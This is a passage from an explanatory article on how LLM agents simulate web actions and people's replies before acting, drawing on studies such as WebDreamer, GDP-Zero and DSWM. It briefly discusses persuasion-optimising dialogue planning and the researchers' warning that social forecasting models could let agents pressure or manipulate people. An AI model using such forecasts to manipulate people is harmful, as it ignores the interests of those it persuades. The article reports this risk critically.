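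Accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In the household, science and adventure environments, it levelled off at about 20,000 recorded attempts. Shopping needed about 70,000, and tool-call predictions were still improving at 160,000. One family's ticket changes will never supply that much data, so a rail-booking model would need records from many customers or from similar sites.

Li and colleagues then tested whether plans made inside the predicted world worked outside it. Seven agents completed tasks with the trained model standing in for the environment, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of the replayed plans divided by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. With Qwen as the world model, the average ratio was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science and 0.92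 for adventures.

For shopping, the ratio was only 0.67. The agents completed 30.2% of the tasks when they used the shop directly, but only 20.1% of the replayed plans succeeded. With the other trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 0.76. WebShop imitates an online shop, and a live shop with changing stock and prices would probably be harder to predict.

The main difficulty was that the world model couldn't predict which products a search would return. Starting GPT-4o's simulations with real search results raised its ratio from 56% to nearly 100%. For Ana's ticket, the assistant should therefore fetch the actual timetable and simulate only the steps after that.

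The world model was also less reliable when weaker agents took actions unlike those in its training data. In the science environment, training on attempts by four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81. When choosing actions, an assistant has to predict the results of bad options accurately in order to reject them. A model trained only on sensible bookings may not accurately predict what happens after someone cancels a non-refundable ticket.

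### How errors compound

One early mistake can spoil the rest of a rollout. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent and never corrected, the probability that all five steps of a rollout are right is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

It falls to 35% for ten steps. The trained model's accuracy for shopping is 79%, so its predictions for five steps would all match exactly only 31% of the time, although some mismatches would be harmless differences in wording.

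Errors at different steps are rarely independent. If each of five steps is right 90% of the time, the probability that all five are right can be anything from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the errors all fall in the same rollouts, for example because the model gets every step wrong for one type of ticket, and 50% if no rollout contains more than one error.

Longer rollouts also helped WebDreamer less. Gu and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three steps, and the system beat direct choice at all three, but by a smaller margin at two and three steps than at one. To look more than one step ahead, it has to choose its next action on a page it has only predicted. It tended to make up convenient buttons that the predicted page didn't contain, so every path appeared to lead towards success and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. With Ana's ticket, both "Change booking"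 and "Cancel ticket" might seem to end in a valid ticket for the right day.

Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, give an approximate upper limit on how much value an agent loses through such errors:

$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + C\,\frac{\delta_{\text{model}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

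Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is the error from leaving relevant facts out of the state, such as whether the fare is refundable. $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the loss from an imperfect search through the options, $\delta_{\text{model}}$ is the error in predicting a single step, and $C$ is a constant. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later outcomes, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles that number from five to ten, which doubles the first term but quadruples the last, so prediction errors matter more as the horizon grows. Holt and colleagues use the formula only to motivate their design and don't estimate its terms.

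### Correcting a forecast with fresh observations

An assistant can keep errors from building up by looking at the real page after every step. WebDreamer carries out only the first action of a rollout, then discards the rest of the forecast and makes a new one. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. The chance of five correct predictions in a row is still 59%, but a wrong prediction no longer affects the next one, which starts from the actual page.

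Checking the current state helps most just before an action that the assistant can't undo. Suppose the assistant predicted that a change would be free, but the payment page shows a £15 fee. It can stop and ask Ana. If it had confirmed the change based on its prediction alone, it would have discovered the fee too late.

Li and colleagues tested a similar check in WebShop, where checking out ends the task. The agent first simulated the result and checked out only if the world model predicted success. Allowing up to four checks raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 61% to 65% and GPT-4o's from 29.4% to 33.9%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4o reached 36.7%, but Claude fell back to 62%. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks change the agent's context and shift its behaviour away from what the world model learned. Repeated checks also make at least one false prediction of success more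 likely, which is a general problem when choosing among noisy scores.

The assistant can also remember what it learned from a wrong forecast. After each attempt at a task, Holt and colleagues' system writes down short facts, such as the location of a hazard in a game. It replays the attempt and keeps a fact only if knowing it would have made the predictions more accurate. In Ana's case, a useful fact might be that this rail company charges for changes made less than a day before departure. The method earned higher total rewards than several alternatives in text games and in ALFWorld. But the system tests each fact on the same attempt it came from, so it can keep a fact that improved the predictions only by coincidence.

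### Running the program instead of predicting it

The assistant can sometimes compute what an action would do instead of guessing. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that in domains with precise rules, running code can replace free-form prediction and gives more reproducible results. To test a new calendar entry, the assistant could copy the calendar data, add the visit and run a program that checks for overlaps. This would find every overlap with events in the calendar, but it would miss Ben's unrecorded work. The copy must be unable to send invitations, or the test would email the guests.

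A program can check a plan in the same way if someone writes the rules down. *SIMMER* (2026) does this for cooking. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. A program checks a language model's plan against these rules step by step and reports failures, including latent ones that ordinary measures of a plan don't reveal. For a ticket change, one precondition might be that the train hasn't left, and one effect would be that the passenger loses the old seat. The assistant can learn these rules without risk by reading the fare conditions.

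In WebDreamer's results, trying actions for real completed more tasks but took much longer. On test copies of three websites, an agent that tried out sequences of clicks and reset the site afterwards completed 26.2% of tasks, while WebDreamer completed about 23%. On the classified-ads site, the agent that tried out clicks took an average of 749 seconds per task, compared with 184 for WebDreamer and 68 for an agent that chose actions directly. Trying actions for real also requires a site that can be reset, and the assistant can't reset a rail company's live site after cancelling Ana's ticket.

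On a live site, a preview is often the best way to find out what an action will do. Many booking sites show the new train and the price difference before asking for payment, and that information comes from the program that will make the change. The assistant should still finish promptly, because another traveller may take the last seat. Prediction remains useful for choosing which pages to open and for actions that have no preview.

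### Deciding when to simulate

Simulating every click would waste time, because most clicks are easy to reverse. A simple way to decide whether to simulate one is to compare the cost of the simulation with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of wrongly giving up a £60 ticket, and a simulation would cut that to 1%. The simulation would prevent an expected loss of 4% of £60, or £2.40. Opening the fare conditions risks almost nothing, so there is no point in simulating it first.

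Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model to decide for itself at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the existing one or skip planning. They call the part of its reasoning that makes this decision the configurator. To create the training examples, they took another model's reasoning and had an annotating model add explicit plans and predicted states. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. For web tasks, they cut the plans in the training examples to at most two steps, because the results of browsing are so uncertain.

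The larger of their two models used between 25.8% and 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive models of similar size, with accuracy close to that of much larger ones. After reinforcement learning, its plans were 22.8% longer on average, but it planned only slightly more often. The tests covered mathematics, science, data tables and finding information online. None of these involves an action like cancelling a ticket, so the results show that the model uses less computation but not that it detects when a mistake would be serious.

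An assistant can have an accurate simulator and still make bad decisions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of the environment to experiment in, so every simulated result was correct. The tasks included sliding boxes around a grid and moving objects with a robot arm. Most models did worse on average with the copy than without it, with only the GPT-5 family as an exception. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and models misused about 15% of the predictions they requested. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing when to simulate, how to read the result and how to act on it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

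Training a model to write forecasts doesn't necessarily make them accurate either. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that models trained on examples of looking ahead learned to produce plausible forecasts with little predictive value. Their remedy is to train the model on a large number of records that include what happened next, before teaching it the format. Reinforcement learning then rewards both accurate forecasts and honest confidence. If the model gives its plan a probability $q$ of success, it receives

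$$R = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. For a plan that works 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

A small model did better on search questions and mathematical problems with this training than with other methods. The penalty depends on an evaluator being able to mark answers right or wrong, which is possible for both kinds of task. An evaluator can also mark the outcome of a ticket change, because the booking page shows whether the date moved, but how Ana's mother reacts to the later date is much harder to mark.

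## Predicting how another person will respond

Suppose the assistant asks Ben before replying to Ana's mother and learns that he has to work this weekend. It must now write to her and propose the following weekend. A short draft reads "This weekend doesn't work. Could you come next weekend?" A longer draft makes the same proposal but adds that Ana and Ben would love to see her and that Ben has a deadline. The assistant can see the new train on a booking site before anyone pays, but it can't see her reply before it sends a message. It has to use her past messages and whatever else it knows about her to predict how she would respond to each draft.

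A model can predict how a person will respond in at least four ways. It can predict one reply, simulate many conversations, list several replies with their probabilities, or predict a change in something like trust without writing a reply. Researchers have tested these methods only on simulated people, except in one small trial with paid crowdworkers.

### One predicted reply

The simplest method is Foresee and Act, which Zhou and colleagues built on their S³AP records. An agent drafts a message, and a language model predicts the next state, including how the other person might interpret the message. The agent then uses the prediction, the draft and the conversation so far to rewrite the message so that it serves the agent's goal better. If the model predicts that the short draft will make Ana's mother believe she is unwelcome, the agent might add the sentence about wanting to see her.

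The agent forecasts the response to a draft message without attaching a probability, then rewrites the message and sends it without forecasting the response to the new version. Zhou and colleagues look only one step ahead to limit computation and compounding errors.

The experiment used 100 simulated conversations from SOTOPIA-hard, a set of scenes in which language models play characters with private goals. GPT-4o always played the other character, and an evaluator scored how fully the agent reached its goal, from 0 to 10. Four models were each tested as the agent and as the source of the predictions. Scores rose in most pairings, by up to 18%, but stayed about the same or fell in some.

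A model that was better at conversation wasn't necessarily better at prediction. Without forecasts, GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but as sources of predictions they scored 6.34 and 6.36. Llama 4 also didn't benefit from some predictions that helped other agents.

With o1 as the agent and o3 as the predictor, scores rose in both cooperative and competitive scenes, but more in the competitive ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent may be using what it learns about the other character's goals. That would help someone haggling over a car, but Ana isn't competing with her mother. Some of the improvement may also come from the rewriting itself, because the agents in the comparison couldn't revise their messages.

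### Why the likeliest reply isn't enough

Predicting only one reply can lead to the wrong action, even if that reply is the most likely one. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, give the example of a seller who can ask for $90 or $80. The buyer would accept $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves without buying. The buyer is more likely than not to accept either offer, so a seller who predicts only the most likely response expects to receive the asking price either way and asks for $90.

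The expected revenue shows that this is a mistake:

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 0 = 54 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 0 = 72$$

The seller should ask for $80, which would bring in $72 on average. Asking for $90 would be better only if the buyer accepted it more than 80% of the time, since 80% of $90 is also $72.

Ana's mother would probably agree to next weekend whichever draft she received, so the assistant might predict the same most likely reply to both. But she would be more likely to take the proposal as a rejection in one draft than in the other. To detect that difference, the assistant also has to consider less likely replies and estimate roughly how likely each one is.

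### Simulating many conversations

An assistant can estimate those probabilities by simulating the conversation repeatedly. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) presents GDP-Zero, a system that does this without any training. It plans a sequence of conversational moves, such as giving a reason or asking a question. A single language model suggests the moves, writes both the system's messages and the other person's replies, and estimates how likely the conversation is to succeed.

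GDP-Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that computer programs have used with great success in the board game Go. The "tree" contains the possible sequences of moves. On each pass, the search follows a promising sequence, adds new moves at its end, estimates the chance of success from there, and updates the average value of every move along the way. To decide which move $a$ to follow from a point $s$, it picks the one with the highest value of

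$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the move's average value so far, $N(s,a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose $c$ is 1, and the search has tried "give a reason" eight times with an average of 0.6 and "ask about her plans" once with a result of 0.5. The first scores 0.6 + 3/9 ≈ 0.93, and the second scores 0.5 + 3/2 = 2.0. The search therefore tries the question next, since one simulation is weak evidence of how well it works. At the end, GDP-Zero chooses the move it tried most often.

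Ordinary tree search would store the simulated reply to each move. If the model happened to simulate an unusually angry reply from Ana's mother, every later simulation on that branch would start from that reply. GDP-Zero instead stores only the sequence of moves and generates the messages again on later passes, an approach called *open-loop* search. In tests that removed parts of the system, this feature contributed the most to persuasiveness.

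To save time, GDP-Zero generates only a set number of versions of a conversation, usually three in these experiments, and then reuses them. With three independent samples, the search has a 73% chance of missing a reply that has a 10% probability.

Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero on persuading people to donate to the charity Save the Children. At 154 points in existing conversations, ChatGPT judged whether a message written with planning was more persuasive than one ChatGPT wrote without it. With 5 simulations, the planned message won 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance, and took 18 seconds. With 20 simulations, it won 53.2% of the time and took 75 seconds. With 50, it won 59.3% of the time and took more than twelve minutes. ChatGPT also preferred GDP-Zero's messages to those of the original human persuaders about 90% of the time, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may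 favour its own writing.

They therefore also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots and rate them. They collected 40 surveys for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT alone and 36 for RAP, a system with strategies from human experts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the crowdworkers rated GDP-Zero 4.30 for increasing their intention to donate, compared with 4.08 for RAP and 3.77 for ChatGPT. The crowdworkers also found GDP-Zero less manipulative than ChatGPT, at 2.29 compared with 2.96. The average probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, but that gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09. The trial shows that people responded well to the planned messages, but it didn't measure whether their replies resembled the simulated ones.

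GDP-Zero also measures success very narrowly, by asking the simulated person whether they would like to donate and rating how willing they seem. An assistant using the same method on Ana's mother would look for the message most likely to get a yes, without considering how she felt about saying it.

### Several replies in one forecast

Pham and colleagues' Distributional Social World Model (DSWM) gives probabilities without running new simulations before each message. For each candidate action, it lists *response clusters* (groups of similar replies), up to a requested number. Each cluster has a sample reply, a probability, and an average value for each outcome measure the agent asks about. The last entry covers all other replies.

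With invented probabilities and a single outcome measure, how welcome Ana's mother feels in the end, forecasts for the two drafts might look like this:

| Her reply | Probability, short draft | Probability, longer draft | How welcome she feels (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to next weekend | 0.55 | 0.75 | 85 |
| Asks whether something is wrong | 0.25 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Says she won't come after all | 0.12 | 0.07 | 20 |
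| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50 |

Under the expected-value rule, the short draft scores about 68 and the longer one about 75, although her most likely reply to either draft is to agree. For simplicity, the table gives each kind of reply the same value under both drafts, but DSWM can value the same reply differently depending on the draft.

DSWM keeps outcome measures separate so that the agent can weigh them against one another. The longer draft would probably make her feel more welcome but score worse on privacy, because it tells her about Ben's work. The agent can also request values for two points in time, immediately after the reply and at the end of the conversation.

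### Fifty trials of the same message

To create training examples for DSWM, Pham and colleagues paused a simulated conversation and saved its complete state, including the characters' private goals. They restarted the conversation from that point 50 times, had the agent take the same action each time, and recorded what the other characters did. For some saved states, they also ran all 50 conversations to the end to see the outcomes. A program calculated some measures, such as revenue, and LLM judges scored others, such as trust.

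They then separated the responses by kind of action, so that an acceptance and a counteroffer would never share a cluster just because their wording was similar. Within each kind, they clustered texts with similar meanings. A cluster's probability is its share of the 50 trials, so a cluster of 30 acceptances would have a probability of 0.6. Its outcome value is the average across its trials. Grouping doesn't change the overall average, because the cluster averages, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the average of all 50 trials.

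Fifty trials are enough to estimate how likely common responses are, but they often include no examples of rare ones. A response with a 5% probability would be absent from all fifty about 8% of the time, and one with a 1% probability about 61% of the time. If a message has a 1% chance of starting a lasting family quarrel, the training data will usually contain no example of that outcome.

All 50 trials also start from the same private facts. For example, if Ana's mother has a hospital appointment next weekend that the assistant doesn't know about, all 50 trials include it. The trials for one saved state therefore show how much Ana's reply varies once those facts are fixed. DSWM gets only the information the agent has, so it has to learn the uncertainty about hidden facts from other conversations that looked similar.

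### The two training stages

DSWM is a small model, with about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights). In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the clusters, probabilities and outcome values in 12,247 examples. This stage teaches the format but can penalise a good forecast for wording or grouping the replies differently.

The second stage uses a form of reinforcement learning known as GRPO. DSWM writes eight forecasts for the same action, and a program scores each one against the 50 recorded responses. Training then makes forecasts like the above-average ones more likely. The score has five parts:

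| What the score rewards | Weight |
|---|---|
| Probabilities close to the recorded frequencies | 0.35 |
| Accurate outcome values | 0.30 |
| Including the responses that occurred | 0.20 |
| Giving little probability to responses that never occurred | 0.10 |
| Avoiding near-duplicate replies | 0.05 |

A forecast in the wrong format gets zero overall.

The part with the largest weight can favour overconfidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ana's mother has the hospital appointment, and that she accepts next weekend in 10% of trials if she has it and in 90% if she doesn't. The overall probability that she accepts is

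$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66.$$

But every set of 50 trials comes from one case or the other, so the recorded frequency is near 90% or near 10%. With two possible responses, this part of the score is one minus the gap between the forecast and the recorded frequency. An honest forecast of 66% scores 0.66 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.76. Under a squared penalty such as the Brier score, 66% would be the best forecast. Pham and colleagues did not test DSWM's calibration, so nobody knows how much this affects its forecasts.

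### Choosing a message with the forecasts

A separate language model, which Pham and colleagues call the actor, proposes up to four actions at each turn, and DSWM forecasts the responses to each. A program then removes some actions in two steps. If the agent must limit a harm such as privacy violations, the program drops any action whose predicted harm is clearly above the lowest available. It then drops an action if another is at least as good on every relevant measure and better on at least one.

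The actor receives the expected outcome values for each candidate action and the two most likely responses to it, with their probabilities. It also receives a combined score for each remaining action. The actor picks one of these remaining actions, and the system sends it unchanged. Foresee and Act instead writes a new message after the forecast.

### Results in five simulated environments

DSWM learned from three environments. In Magentic-NL, customers negotiate with restaurants and building contractors. SOTOPIA is role-play between two characters, and AgentSense has scenes from film and television scripts. Pham and colleagues also tested DSWM in two environments it had not learned from. In ProMediate, the agent mediates between parties who disagree, and in SOTOPIA-ToM, three to five agents must share information while keeping some of it private. The language models that played the characters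 in the tests, including Claude Sonnet 5, were different from those in training.

DSWM had the best average on 13 of 15 measures. These aren't 13 independent successes, because some measures contain others. The overall SOTOPIA score, for instance, includes the score for reaching goals. The negotiation results allow a comparison with the other methods. They give the average benefit to the customer in the scenarios' currency when the agent played the customer:

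| Method | Trained on simulated conversations? | Customer utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | No | 179.98 |
| Foresee and Act | No | 188.03 |
| Choice among candidates, no forecast | No | 195.46 |
| One predicted response | Yes | 206.05 |
| Expected outcome values only | Yes | 208.68 |
| GDP-Zero | No | 239.25 |
| 30 sampled responses | Yes | 255.56 |
| DSWM, first training stage only | Yes | 261.28 |
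| DSWM, both stages | Yes | 272.82 |

Foresee and Act did no better here than choosing among several drafts without a forecast, which fits the suspicion that part of its benefit comes from giving the agent a second attempt. GDP-Zero did well for a method without training, which suggests that simulating several responses is useful in itself. DSWM's lead over 30 sampled responses is 17.26 (95% confidence interval 8.10 to 26.40).

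DSWM also used fewer tokens and less time than repeated sampling. In SOTOPIA, it took 812 tokens and 1.28 seconds per candidate action, while generating 30 sampled responses took 13,140 tokens and 6.2 seconds. Evaluating four drafts to Ana's mother would therefore take about 3,200 tokens instead of 53,000. A model that predicted only expected values took even less, at 112 tokens and 0.19 seconds per action. These figures exclude training, which required simulating each action 50 times.

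DSWM's predicted values were also more accurate. Pham and colleagues compared predicted final outcome values in SOTOPIA with those from 50 fresh trials per action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.116 for DSWM, 0.151 for 30 sampled responses, and 0.178 for a single sampled response.

### What each part of the forecast contributes

Pham and colleagues tested whether the less likely responses matter by keeping only the most likely one and treating it as certain. The table compares this version with the full method on each environment's main measure.

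| Environment and main measure | Full DSWM | Likeliest response only |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-NL, customer utility | 272.82 | 243.85 |
| SOTOPIA, goal score (0 to 10) | 8.21 | 7.87 |
| AgentSense, goal completion (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| ProMediate, change in consensus (−1 to 1) | 0.0628 | 0.0526 |
| SOTOPIA-ToM, information management (0 to 1) | 0.2508 | 0.2187 |

Results fell in all five environments. But 243.85 is well above the 206.05 of the model trained to predict one response, so something else must explain part of DSWM's advantage. Possible reasons are that its outcome values average over many similar trials and that it had the second training stage, which the other model didn't.

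A list of plausible replies is of limited use if the assistant assigns them badly wrong probabilities. When Pham and colleagues gave every response the same probability, customer utility fell to 254.60, though the SOTOPIA score barely changed. When they randomly reassigned the probabilities among the responses, customer utility fell to 209.53, little better than with a single predicted response.

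Reading the predicted replies also helped the actor, even when the expected values stayed the same. In AgentSense, goal completion fell from 0.72 to 0.63 when the actor couldn't see the text of the replies, and to 0.60 when it couldn't see their probabilities either. The text made no difference in the negotiations, probably because the filter there usually left only the action with the highest predicted payoff.

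In one SOTOPIA scene, Mia wants quiet for her noise-sensitive dog, while Sophia wants some trees trimmed before her daughter visits. With the full forecasts, the actor proposed hiring a certified arborist at a quieter time, which had the best result of the four options. With only expected values, it chose a general promise to handle the work, which had a slightly higher predicted score (0.720 compared with 0.717). Pham and colleagues selected this single example, but it shows how a predicted reply can help when the scores are nearly tied.

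Separate clusters are also useful when a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on another. SOTOPIA-ToM scores an agent partly on sharing information with the right people and partly on asking for what it lacks, and it multiplies the scores before taking a fourth root. Pham and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the other measures are perfect. Action A leads to scores of 1.0 and 0.2, or of 0.2 and 1.0, with equal probability. Action B leads to 0.8 and 0.4, or to 0.4 and 0.8. Both actions average 0.6 on each measure, so they look equally good from the averages. But every outcome of A is worth

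$$(1.0 \times 0.2)^{1/4} \approx 0.67,$$

while every outcome of B is worth about 0.75. An assistant would face the same problem if it wanted to avoid weekends that delight Ana and make Ben miserable, or the reverse. The average happiness of each could look fine even though one of them always had a bad time.

### Where DSWM did worse and what remains untested

Other methods had better averages than DSWM on two measures. One was how accurately AgentSense characters answered questions about what they had learned. DSWM scored 0.88, compared with 0.95 for Foresee and Act and 0.91 for a single predicted response. For this task, a detailed picture of one likely situation may be more useful than a range of possible replies.

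The other was the rate of serious privacy violations in SOTOPIA-ToM. The second training stage raised it slightly, from 0.228 to 0.245, while improving most other measures. Both rates are lower than the 0.349 of an agent without forecasts, but they are still high for an assistant that knows about Ben's work and Ana's family.

Some of DSWM's advantages are also uncertain. In a separate set of 300 paired conversations per environment, it clearly beat 30 sampled responses in four environments, but in ProMediate the confidence interval for the difference included zero. In AgentSense, its lead over the model that predicts only expected values was 0.02 and could be due to chance. Forecasts don't always help, since an agent with 30 sampled responses did worse in AgentSense than one with no forecasts.

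An LLM judge scored every environment except the negotiations. One of the researchers rated 400 of the conversations by hand without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings correlated with the judge's scores at between 0.68 and 0.76. This is only partial agreement, and a single rater who worked on the project isn't an independent check.

The forecasts of final outcomes also assume that the agent will stop forecasting after the current message, but in practice it makes new forecasts at every turn. DSWM may therefore undervalue a message that opens a delicate subject and leads to a good outcome only if the agent handles that subject well in the next message.

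Pham and colleagues state that all the partners in their experiments were language models and that transfer to people remains untested. DSWM learned how other language models respond, and a model that predicts Claude Sonnet 5 well could still be wrong about Ana's mother. Real families also have years of shared history, which these scenes lack. Researchers can't use the 50-trial method directly on people, because they can't send a real person the same message 50 times from the same starting point.

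They also warn that a model of this kind could help an agent pressure or manipulate people. They recommend that any use with people involve consent, disclosure that an AI is taking part, and goals that take the other person's interests into account. For Ana's household, this means the assistant should consider her mother's interests when it compares the drafts, even though her mother isn't one of its users.

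### Predicting trust without writing a reply

Written replies can hide the information an assistant most needs, as Ben's "fine" does. Predicting the next few replies as text could make this worse, since each prediction would be based on words that already left out part of his state of mind.

*Imagine, Don't Narrate*, an MIT Media Lab preprint by Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, proposes predicting how a conversation will develop without generating text. Their model, Social-JEPA, turns a conversation between two people into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and predicts how those numbers will change. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun and first used for images and video. A separate paper also called *Social-JEPA* (2026) examines whether independently trained models learn compatible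 embeddings and does not concern conversation.

During training, Social-JEPA compares its predicted embedding with one that a slowly changing copy of its encoder produces from the later conversation. It does this over several steps at a time. Training doesn't require labels for how much trust or resistance a person felt at each turn, which would be very hard to collect for real conversations.

MIT Media Lab's project page for *Interaction World Models* gives the example of a crisis-support agent talking to a distressed caller. Suggesting another way to look at the problem may reduce confusion when the caller's resistance is low, but can provoke a defensive reaction when it is high. The agent compares broad strategies, such as "validate" and "reframe", by predicting how each would affect the caller over the next few turns. After the caller replies, it forecasts again. Web agents use the same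 method, called model predictive control.

To test the model, Platnick and colleagues built LID-Bench, a synthetic test bed in which they know the hidden states and the rules for how those states change. They compared Social-JEPA, which has 125 million parameters with only 500,000 of them trained, with three text-generating models of 117 to 350 million parameters. They report that Social-JEPA predicted the hidden states 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurately and ran its rollouts 1,059 to 2,314 times as fast.

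According to Platnick and colleagues, the text models had also learned how the hidden states change, but lost the information when they turned their predictions into words. By the fifth step, they had lost 89% to 100% of it. MIT Media Lab reports that tripling the number of parameters didn't close the gap. But even the largest of these text models has less than a tenth of DSWM's parameters, and current assistants use much larger models, so the result doesn't establish that a large modern model would lose as much.

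A test with known hidden states lets researchers check every prediction, which they couldn't do with Ana's mother. But the researchers also choose the hidden states and the rules for how they change, so success shows only that a model can recover those rules. Real trust may not behave like a single quantity that rises and falls with each message. Ana's mother's trust might depend on one remark from years ago, or on something her sister said on the phone that morning. A model could predict the synthetic states perfectly and still fail on a real conversation with her, because it misreads her words or because her feelings follow different rules.

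Strategies are also less specific than messages. Both drafts to Ana's mother could count as "validate" if each acknowledged that she wanted to come, but she might react very differently to them. The assistant would still need another model to write the message, and the forecast would not cover the exact wording. Ana would also have trouble checking the forecast, because it is a list of numbers rather than a predicted reply that she could recognize as something her mother would never write.

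## Several people acting at once in open settings

Ana's mother agrees to come the following weekend, and Ana decides to hold a family lunch at a restaurant on the Saturday. She asks the assistant to invite six relatives. Each of them could accept, decline or ask for another day, so the number of possible combinations of replies is

$$3^6 = 729.$$

Suppose that accepting is each relative's likeliest reply, with a probability of 0.6, and that they all decide independently. The likeliest combination is then that everyone accepts, but its probability is only

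$$0.6^6 \approx 0.047.$$

An assistant that plans for the most likely set of replies will be wrong more than 95% of the time.

A conversation with one person also has 729 possible paths if it lasts six turns with three possible replies at each. But the assistant can read each reply before it writes the next message, so it can drop the paths that didn't happen and make a new forecast. With the six relatives, the assistant has to choose the date and word a single invitation to all of them before any of them replies. A second round of replies would raise the number of combinations to 729², or 531,441.

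The assistant rarely needs to know the exact combination. If the restaurant requires at least four guests for its private room, only the number of acceptances matters. With the same probabilities, there is a 54% chance that at least four of the six will accept. Adding people is therefore less of a problem when the outcome depends on a total than when it depends on who does what, such as whether two relatives who have quarrelled both come.

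### Why the replies aren't independent

Relatives often have the same reasons for accepting or declining. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a rail strike that Saturday, and each relative accepts with a probability of 0.75 if the trains run and 0.15 if they don't. Each person's overall probability of accepting is still 0.6, but the forecast for the group changes.

| Result | Independent replies | Replies that depend on a possible strike |
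|---|---|---|
| All six accept | 4.7% | 13.3% |
| At least four accept | 54% | 62% |
| Nobody accepts | 0.4% | 9.4% |

An empty table is about 23 times as likely as the independent forecast implies, which matters if the restaurant requires a deposit. An assistant could give the right odds for each relative separately and still miss this risk. To account for it, the assistant should first sample whether the strike happens and then sample all six replies given that result.

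People also respond to one another. Ana's brother may accept once he hears that their sister is coming, or decline for the same reason. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of influence among simulated people. In each run, 48 language-model agents judged whether a medical statement was correct. They first answered alone. Then, in each of ten rounds, every agent saw how many of its neighbours in the network agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and answered again.

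A simple statistical model closely reproduced how much the group ended up agreeing, using only each agent's current belief and the share of the whole group that held each belief. Knowing which agent was which also helped predict individual agents' final beliefs, at least in groups that mixed different language models. The assistant may likewise find it easier to forecast how many relatives will come to a lunch than which ones. But these agents were discussing drug treatments, and people deciding whether to attend a lunch may influence one another quite differently.

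### Separating what others do from how the world responds

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a model's forecasts are without information about what other people will do. It defines an *event world* as a system in which several actors make their own decisions, the state can change even when the agent does nothing, and the agent has only a log of past events that shows part of that state. A family's messages and calendars would fit this definition.

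Like Zhou and colleagues, they separate what other people will do from how the world will respond, and they add up the results over every combination of other people's actions:

$$P(O_{t+\Delta} \mid H_t, A^i) = \sum_{A^{-i}} P(A^{-i} \mid H_t, A^i)\; P(O_{t+\Delta} \mid H_t, A^i, A^{-i})$$

$H_t$ is the log up to time $t$, $A^i$ is what the agent plans to do, $A^{-i}$ is what everyone else does, and $O_{t+\Delta}$ is what the agent will observe after a horizon $\Delta$.

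Suppose the restaurant gives Ana the private room 95% of the time if at least four relatives accept, and 20% of the time if fewer do. Using the 54% from the independent forecast, the probability that she gets the room is

$$0.54 \times 0.95 + 0.46 \times 0.20 \approx 0.61.$$

The assistant may understand the restaurant's policy perfectly and still be this uncertain, because it doesn't know how the relatives will answer. Once they reply, the forecast will move to 95% or 20%.

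### Diplomacy games and Polymarket trades

Ni and colleagues tested language models on records of real people's decisions in two settings. The first was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. In each round, called a phase, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The records came from 33,279 games on the website webDiplomacy in which players couldn't send messages. A program that applies the rules reproduced 99.7% of these games exactly, so Ni and colleagues could also use it to find out what other orders would have led to.

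The second setting was Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The price of a share lies between 0 and 1 and serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The data contain 79 million orders in 4,176 markets. The models had to predict how the price would change over the next hour.

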